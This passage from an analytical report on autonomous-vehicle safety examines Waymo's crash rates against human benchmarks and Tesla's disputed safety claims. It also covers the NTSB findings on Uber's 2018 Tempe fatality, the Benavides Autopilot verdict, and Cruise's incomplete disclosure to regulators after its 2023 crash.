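| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

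Three serious crashes is a small count, but it is far below the expected 58. If chance were the only source of error in Waymo's count, the true reduction in serious crashes would probably lie between 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo had reported a 92 per cent reduction through December 2025, which also implies three crashes, against an expected 38. The count apparently did not rise in the following six months, but it may be incomplete, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and classes a case as "unknown" until it obtains one.

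The counts also show why minor crashes are a weak guide to severe ones. About one injury crash in 18 was serious in the human benchmark, compared with about one in 61 for Waymo. An engineer who applied the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted ten serious ones, which overstates the danger. With another company's software, the same method could understate it.

### Who did the counting

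Waymo's researchers carried out these comparisons, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. Quartz reported in 2026 that critics had asked for more independent evaluation. Outsiders can check much of the work, because the crash reports go to a federal agency and Waymo publishes the list of crashes it counted. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* counted roughly 60 crashes in the company's reports that involved an injury or an airbag, which is consistent with the study. The mileage comes from Waymo alone, but the company would need to have overstated it more than fivefold to cancel out the difference in injury crashes.

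The most thorough outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from all operators between 2021 and 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes under manual driving, incidents off public roads and events that were not crashes, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had been an ordinary one, without expensive sensors or a well-known company's name.

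Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than the human drivers in the sample, but its rate is still 67 per cent lower when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city.

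Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's cars also had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers did, but that figure is based on three crashes, too few to support a conclusion either way.

Teoh and colleagues are independent of Waymo, but they used its mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. They also had to judge many crashes from descriptions written by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, shows how such descriptions can mislead, using a language model to classify the federal reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification,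 based only on the companies' descriptions, matched this in seven.

Jang avoided the need for mileage data by looking at what kinds of crashes automated cars have. Using the recorded contact points, Jang found that driverless cars were seldom the striking vehicle in rear-end collisions. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These findings cannot show that automated cars crash less often, but they are consistent with the studies that measured crash rates.

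### How much the benchmark matters

For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo raises its benchmark to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. Adjusting the IIHS rates from Teoh and colleagues in the same way gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, very close to Waymo's 1.95 and 2.49, but only 1.87 for San Francisco.

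Most of the remaining gap is probably geographical. The IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places, whereas Waymo's benchmark concentrates on the dense streets where its cars do most of their driving. Waymo's choice is closer to a like-for-like comparison, but it also makes the company look better. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco is still 47 per cent below the unadjusted IIHS rate, compared with the 90 per cent it reports against its own benchmark.

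Without the adjustment for unreported injuries, Waymo's advantage over human drivers across all its cities would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably make human drivers look better than they are.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and older cars with fewer safety features. A passenger choosing between a self-driving car and a sober friend would want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance claims do help show how much the older cars matter. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insurance pricing, summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general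 and 90 per cent fewer than for drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

### Empty cars, missing roads and changing software

A car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, and Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes they studied were empty. Jang compared how often crashes of similar severity injured someone when the vehicles were automated and when they were human-driven, and estimated that empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the difference.

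Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Its reductions in airbag crashes and injury crashes are both 82 per cent, which supports this. The empty miles still matter to a city deciding whether robotaxis reduce harm. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger. That would still be 64 per cent below the human benchmark, compared with 82 per cent when all miles are counted.

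Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too little on freeways to draw conclusions about them. None of its established cities gets much snow. The company also leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, because police data also omit vehicles that made no contact, so the comparison would not count a cyclist who swerved around a badly placed Waymo and fell.

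The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo drives about 15 million miles a month and, at its average rate, has a serious-injury crash about once every six months. A release five times as dangerous as the average would still cause less than one a month. Engineers would probably notice the problem sooner from ordinary injury crashes, which happen about ten times a month. But a good average over 271 million miles cannot show that last week's update is safe, and Waymo relies on separate tests before each release.

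### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports on Level 4 vehicles through 2024, but for Waymo this was weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about one over Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as those drivers would have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

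Waymo could now tell the public more by releasing its count of fatal crashes, even if the number is too small for a precise estimate. At that human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. Any that Waymo had would be among its three crashes in the "serious injury or worse" category. If all three were fatal, luck could easily explain the shortfall from six, but it would be an unlikely explanation if none were.

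### Tesla's safety claims

Tesla makes bolder claims on weaker evidence. They concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is a driver assistance system. Tesla's finance chief reportedly said that a car using it was "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, displayed a chart claiming "85% less crashes". In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. Drawing on a Reuters investigation and on Koopman's analysis, the senators described several mismatches:

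- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many towed cars have no airbag deployment. If airbags deployed in 40 per cent of tow-away crashes, a perfectly average car would look 60 per cent safer than average.
- It compared its cars with all cars on American roads, which are much older on average. The insurance figures in the Waymo study imply that recent models have roughly 15 to 20 per cent fewer claims than the average car, so this could explain only a small part of a tenfold difference.
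- It attributed a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while federal reporting uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over six seconds before the crash, Tesla's figures leave it out.
- It relied on data that cars transmit automatically, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends them.

This does not prove that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. The senators relied on other people's investigations, and better data might still show a benefit. But Tesla's figures cannot support its advertised claims about how many times safer FSD is. Even a perfect count could not show how well the car would drive alone, because it would measure the software together with the human who corrects it, on roads where drivers chose to switch it on.

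Waymo's record does not show that Tesla's cars are safe, because the companies use different sensors and software and only Waymo's figures come from cars without a driver. One robotaxi company's safety record may not apply to another's cars, even in the same city. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found that Cruise crashed more often per mile than Waymo.

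Other developers may have good records, but outsiders cannot tell. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues caution that Waymo's good results may not carry over to cities it enters later.

### Judging early tests by later results

There is strong evidence that Waymo's current cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where they operate. Some officials see this as a reason to be less demanding. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, responded to the IIHS study by complaining that people had expected automated vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*).

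The way Google's test programme turned out doesn't show that the company was right to start it in 2009, because nobody knew the outcome then. Even in 2016, RAND warned that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many were on the road. Someone who drives home drunk has acted recklessly even if nobody is hurt, and a developer who tests recklessly is likewise still to blame if luck prevents any harm.

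Even if Google's early tests had been reckless, they would probably have killed nobody. Human drivers would cause about 0.014 deaths in 1.3 million miles. A fleet ten times as dangerous would have had an 87 per cent chance of killing nobody over the same distance, so Google's clean record does not show that its tests were careful. Better evidence would be how the company trained and supervised its safety drivers, what it tried first in simulation and on tracks, and whether it was prepared to stop.

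Someone who judges policies by their consequences can reply that whether Google deserves praise or blame matters less than whether governments should let other companies do the same. Later results are relevant to that second question because they show that road testing can lead to a much safer driver, which was only a hope in 2009. But a government that opens its roads cannot admit only the companies that will succeed. Arizona admitted Uber as well as Waymo, so a fair account of its policy has to include both Elaine Herzberg's death and the injuries Waymo's cars have avoided.

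Arizona's policy may still have prevented much more harm than it caused, since Waymo estimates that its cars have already avoided 55 crashes with a serious injury or death. But this compares open roads with no testing at all, and Arizona could also have admitted both companies on stricter terms, such as working emergency brakes and closer supervision of the safety drivers. Waymo's later success justifies the looser rules only if stricter ones would have prevented or badly delayed it.

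## Does hurry make testing more dangerous than it needs to be?

A developer can speed up its road tests by adding cars and staff, which exposes more people to the tests, or by dropping precautions that take time and money, which makes every mile more dangerous. Uber's programme in Tempe, Arizona, did some of both before one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018. The crash is unusually well documented because the car recorded what its software computed and where its safety driver was looking. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

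### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself along Mill Avenue, a lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crossing. Signs prohibited crossing there, although a brick path on the central reservation looked like a place to walk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. For the next four seconds, the software misclassified her and wrongly predicted her path.

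| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
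| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record that the supposed vehicle or bicycle had been moving steadily across the road. It also did not treat pedestrians as likely to cross the road away from a marked crossing. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers and the drivers encountered them routinely.

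Uber had also restricted emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, roughly three-quarters of the car's maximum on that road, the software did nothing for one second. The delay gave the software time to rule out a false alarm and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the collision was unavoidable after that second, the car did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

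The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, if it had started braking 1.2 seconds earlier, with the same maximum force but building up to it as quickly as Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Pedestrians are much more likely to survive a collision at that speed.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

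That left the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time.

### Probable cause and contributing causes

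The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also listed several contributing causes:

- Uber assessed risk poorly. Its self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience of safety management.
- Uber supervised its safety drivers poorly. A camera filmed them, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's.
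- Uber had no adequate means of dealing with automation complacency.
- Herzberg crossed away from a crossing, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the tests sufficiently.

The NTSB attributed all of Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona's oversight committee met only twice and that state officials had collected no safety information from the companies. The NTSB urged Arizona to review developers' plans before allowing tests and wanted federal safety assessments to become mandatory.

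Automation complacency is the loss of attention that comes with supervising a system that rarely fails. Researchers have found it among air traffic controllers, pilots and ships' crews. People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, so as the software improves, its human supervisor can get worse at catching the failures that remain.

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and its safety driver catches 99 per cent of them, so one mistake every 10,000 miles goes uncorrected. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, but the driver, who now has little to do, catches only 90 per cent. The rate of uncorrected mistakes is unchanged, and the public is no safer.

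Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. On her first loop that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that its software was disengaging, and she took over within three seconds. But Uber's design relied on her to notice dangers that set off no alarm until it was too late.

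### Deadlines and warnings

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, along with a tablet that made logging simpler. Uber told the NTSB that this change allowed it to run more test vehicles. The change is the clearest link between hurry and danger in the case, because it let Uber test more but also removed a person who might have noticed Herzberg, or Vasquez's phone.

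Some employees had raised safety concerns about the change, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). Uber may not have needed the extra staff time. When the crash happened, it had 254 safety drivers for 40 cars in Tempe, enough to put two people in every car for two shifts a day, seven days a week.

Uber's self-driving unit was under pressure to show results. It planned to open a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to Morris. The company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the unit, according to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018), and the unit's managers wanted to impress him with a ride that spring.

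In November 2018 Business Insider described the preparations, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. A year earlier, a product manager had set a target for a big demonstration of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They later restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

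The timing suggests that Uber gave up safety for a smoother ride, but the reason the engineers gave in their email was that a car braking suddenly for a false alarm can cause a crash if drivers behind are not paying attention. That danger was real, and the change could also have made the ride smoother. With more time, a team could have tested at lower speeds, or stayed on a closed track, until false alarms were rarer. Several employees told Business Insider that Uber's simulation and track testing were weak.

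Business Insider also reported that some staff earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had ended the practice. But Uber conceded in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers reward miles driven without human help, a safety driver may hesitate to take over.

By March 2018 Uber's cars were struggling to reach the company's target of 13 miles between interventions, while Waymo reported nearly 5,600 miles in California, according to *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayashi, 2018). The comparison makes Uber look worse than it was, because Google's project, which later became Waymo, reported 124 disengagements for 2016 but left out many thousands that it considered routine (*Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving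 Cars Need Human Help*, BuzzFeed News). Even so, a car that needed help every 13 miles depended heavily on the person watching it.

Five days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller emailed Uber executives and lawyers about safety. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes his warning that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February". *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (Leftlane News, 2018) reports that Miller thought several safety drivers lacked proper training or vetting, and that he asked Uber to put a second person back in each car.

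The NTSB's crash count is less alarming than Miller's. Over about 18 months, the NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents with the software driving, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck Uber's car. Miller may also have been counting minor damage and incidents during manual driving. Five days also gave managers little time to act, though they had known for months about the objections to using one driver.

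The NTSB did not list schedule pressure among the causes of the crash. The evidence for it comes largely from unnamed employees, and one engineer blamed poor communication between teams instead. Hurry is a plausible explanation for why Uber removed its safeguards, but the tests were dangerous because those safeguards were missing.

### Who answered for the crash

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023).

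A common objection is that blaming the safety driver hides the company's choices. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a driver a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Uber had designed its system to hold back from braking, switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, and given one person a task that people are known to do badly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's seat to respond instantly.

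Vasquez had a few seconds to respond, which would have been enough if she had been watching. She had set up her phone before the car left the garage, although Uber banned phone use, so boredom during the drive doesn't fully explain her inattention. A person who takes a paid job protecting the public has a duty to do it, however dull it is.

This shows that Vasquez did wrong, but it doesn't clear Uber, because two parties can both be seriously at fault for the same death. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule, even though it seldom checked. Its policy was to dismiss such drivers, but it retrained nine of them and let them stay. Uber therefore knew that some of its safety drivers looked at their phones, and still ran a test in which one glance at the wrong moment could kill someone.

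### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and resumed in Pittsburgh nine months later, with many of the missing precautions in place.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Supervisors rarely watched recordings | A camera detects when the driver looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |
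| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | Suppressed for a second, and not used just to soften a collision | Immediate, and used to soften a collision |
| Pedestrians | Software lost their past positions if it reclassified them | Software keeps those positions and expects jaywalking |
| Safety management | No safety department | A department independent of the developers |
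| Test route | City streets at up to 45 mph | A one-mile loop at up to 25 mph |

Some of these changes took little effort. Uber got the Volvo system working alongside its own by changing the frequency of its radars and agreeing with Volvo on which system's brake commands should take priority. Reviewing the recordings Uber was already making would have taken little more than supervisors' time.

A second person in each car adds little to the cost of testing by this industry's standards. If Uber had hired another 254 safety drivers in Tempe at $60,000 each, it would have spent about $15 million more a year. Business Insider put the annual spending of Uber's self-driving unit at $600 million or more, so the increase would have been at most 2.5 per cent. In 2019 all six developers testing in Pennsylvania had two people in their cars, though the state did not strictly require it.

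Other precautions slow learning considerably. A developer that never left a one-mile loop would learn little about the rest of a city. When Uber simulated the crash with its newer software, the car started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. This does not show that its engineers should have found every fault sooner, because it is easier to see which faults matter after a crash. But Uber did not need hindsight to put two people in each car, because it had been doing so until a few months before the crash.

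### When customers do the supervising

Tesla has relied on its customers to supervise unfinished software. It released a test version of Full Self-Driving to a small group of owners in October 2020, and by the end of 2022 it had offered the software to everyone in North America who had bought the option. It warned them that the car "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The owner is legally the driver, but Tesla uses data from customers' cars to find faults and improve the software, as it would in a test programme.

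Uber gave its safety drivers at least three weeks of training. They practised on a closed course with moving dummies, passed written and driving tests, and then drove set routes with a mentor. A Tesla owner needs only an ordinary licence to use the car's driver-assistance system, and may use it on unfamiliar roads, when tired or with children in the back. Owners have no employer to limit their hours or dismiss them. They may have bought the system to make driving less work, which would give them a reason to relax.

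Tesla's approach has some advantages. An owner knows the car, has chosen to use the system and can switch it off at any time. Tesla's cars also monitor their drivers, at first by sensing force on the steering wheel and later with a cabin camera as well. Training alone is not enough to keep people attentive, since Vasquez was inattentive despite completing all of Uber's training.

In 2013 Google let some untrained employees use a motorway version of its self-driving software in their own time, on condition that they watched the road. Cameras in the cars recorded them using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. Google then gave up on driver assistance and concentrated on cars that would need no supervisor.

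The NTSB found similar behaviour among Tesla's customers. It named inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. NHTSA has conducted several larger investigations:

- From 2021 to 2024 it examined Autopilot, after a series of crashes into stopped emergency vehicles. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes, and in 59 of the crashes it studied, the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more. In April 2024 it began to examine whether Tesla's Autopilot recall of the previous December had worked.
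- In October 2024 it began investigating Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. It has since moved to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage that can lead to a recall, covering 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek.
- In October 2025 it opened an investigation into reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

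An open investigation is not a finding that a car is defective, and a Tesla crash can be the driver's fault. In 2026 the NTSB found that a driver whose Model 3 hit a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator fully and overridden Autopilot, as Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports. But the 59 crashes are hard to explain if owners were supervising as Tesla instructed, because five seconds is longer than the NTSB thought an attentive driver would have needed in Tempe.

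### The Benavides verdict

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between Tesla and a customer. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

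Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* reports that the company accused the plaintiffs of inventing a story that blamed the car when the driver had "admitted and accepted responsibility". The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the name Autopilot misled people. In the ruling that sent the case to trial, the judge had also mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Tesla had staged the footage.

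In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. According to the law firm WSHB, this was the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing the company has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. According to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce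 the punitive damages to about $129 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August.

The verdict concerns one crash and an early version of Autopilot, and the appeal court may overturn it. But the jury held the driver mainly responsible and still made the company pay for its share of the fault, which the criminal case over Tempe could not do. No jury ever divided the fault between Uber and Vasquez, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

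### Developers that took longer

Google began road tests about six years before Uber set up its self-driving unit, and Daisuke Wakabayashi of the New York Times told Cheddar that Uber was "racing to catch up". Google's early tests killed nobody, but with so few miles driven, this is weak evidence that its slower pace made the tests safer.

The two companies' use of their cameras is better evidence. Google watched its recordings, learned that people stop paying attention, and changed its plans. Uber also recorded its safety drivers but seldom watched the recordings, and it relied on the drivers' attention even more after removing the second person.

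Waymo could also be a misleading example because it is the developer that succeeded. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, worked on the technology for about six years and closed in 2022 without opening a driverless service to the general public. Patience does not guarantee a working product. But this is a weaker objection to the safeguards, because the case for them is based on how the Tempe crash happened rather than on which companies survived.

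Money explains some of the difference. Alphabet's advertising profits could support a slow project for more than a decade, while Uber was making heavy losses and its new chief executive had reason to ask what its self-driving unit was achieving. But Uber could have enforced a ban on phones without Alphabet's wealth, and having a wealthy parent company does not guarantee caution. General Motors owned Cruise, which expanded quickly in San Francisco until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023.

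Rapid growth does not always make driving more dangerous. Waymo's total driverless mileage nearly quintupled between January 2025 and June 2026, while its injury crash rate stayed well below the human benchmark. By then Waymo had years of test results and no longer relied on a person, who could get bored, to catch its cars' mistakes. Uber's software was much less mature when the company went from two people in each test car to one. Keeping the second person might have meant fewer test miles, but the crash stopped Uber's testing for nine months.

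## Will developers tell regulators what goes wrong?

Before Elaine Herzberg's death, Uber knew that some of its safety drivers used their phones. Arizona's officials, who collected no safety information from the companies, had little chance of finding out. Disclosure rules are meant to get such information to regulators. They specify which events a company must report, to whom and how soon, and the penalty for failing to report. A government can adopt them without first deciding how safe a car must be.

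### From voluntary assessments to compulsory crash reports

The first federal attempt at safety disclosure was voluntary. In 2017 NHTSA invited developers to publish safety self-assessments describing how they dealt with 12 topics, such as cybersecurity, crash protection and what the car does when its system fails. NHTSA did not approve or reject them. Uber published its first in November 2018, eight months after the Tempe crash. By late 2019 only 16 developers had published one.

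After investigating that crash, the NTSB (2019) recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from anyone testing, or planning to test, an automated driving system on public roads (H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA continually evaluate the assessments and determine whether each company had appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of its safety drivers (H-19-48). The NTSB urged Arizona to have experts review companies' plans before granting permits, and asked the national association of state motor vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same.

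H-19-48 was the more demanding of the two recommendations because NHTSA would have had to evaluate the assessments. Uber could truthfully have written in a compulsory assessment that a camera filmed its safety drivers, but someone at NHTSA would still have had to ask how often supervisors watched the recordings.

NHTSA adopted neither recommendation. In 2020 it opened a website where companies could volunteer information about their tests, and in June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes. The NTSB had wanted federal officials to examine a company's safeguards before anything went wrong, but under the order they learn about a failure after a crash, and only if the company reports it properly.

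### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. The car stopped with her still underneath.

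The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the fullest account of what Cruise did next, in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. At 3:45 a.m., a Cruise director, Matt Wood, told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Senior leaders discussed the dragging that morning, and more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise briefed government officials. Cruise staff wrote in notes for the meeting with NHTSA that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue".

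Nobody from Cruise mentioned it at that meeting, or at one with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an hour later. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions, but Wood's home internet connection kept failing. At the NHTSA meeting he also paused the video at the moment of impact to take questions, and never restarted it.

Cruise's engineers asked the same day whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt called the crash a rare "edge case". The cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for three more weeks. The DMV had the power to stop them, but could not judge whether it should without knowing how the car had behaved.

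### Two accounts of one meeting

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The table compares the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) with Quinn Emanuel's findings.

| Question | DMV | Quinn Emanuel |
|---|---|---|
| What did Cruise show the DMV on 3 October? | Video that ended when the car first stopped | Probably the full video, though connection problems may have hidden the end |
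| Did Cruise mention the dragging? | No | No |
| When did the DMV receive the full video? | 13 October | 13 October |
| Did Cruise mislead the DMV? | Yes, by leaving out safety information | Not intentionally, on the evidence reviewed |

The main conflict is over how much of the video Cruise showed the DMV, and the evidence is mixed. The meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. But DMV officials later asked for the "9 camera view" they remembered, which suggests that Cruise had shown them something longer. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled the full video, while one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current or former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators, and it was working for Cruise and Cruise's owner, General Motors (GM).

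Both accounts could be largely true if Cruise started the full video and the officials never saw the end of it. Even then, Cruise would have had an obvious duty to tell them about the dragging. Several employees recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed it. These recollections were mostly second-hand, but they are hard to reconcile with a simple technical mishap.

That afternoon Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, and it played without trouble. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Its staff evidently would answer a direct question, but officials had to see the end of the video to know what to ask.

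### The written reports

Cruise also had to describe the crash to NHTSA in writing. The Standing General Order required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but the report Cruise filed on 3 October left out the dragging. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had written the draft. A lawyer who knew that the car had moved suggested changes to the draft but did not suggest adding the movement. In a second report a week later, the paralegal stated that there were no updates. Cruise disclosed the dragging in a third report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to do so.

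Cruise's staff had some reason to think that NHTSA already knew about the dragging. They had sent NHTSA the full video a few hours after the meeting on 3 October, and ten days later an official confirmed that the agency had noticed the dragging. But sending the video did not excuse Cruise's two incomplete written reports.

Cruise misled journalists more plainly. It kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, after its leaders knew otherwise. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that at some point this became intentional. Smith also criticises Quinn Emanuel's report for revealing nothing about GM's internal discussions. Even the number of cameras on the car is blacked out in the report's technical appendix.

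### What silence cost Cruise

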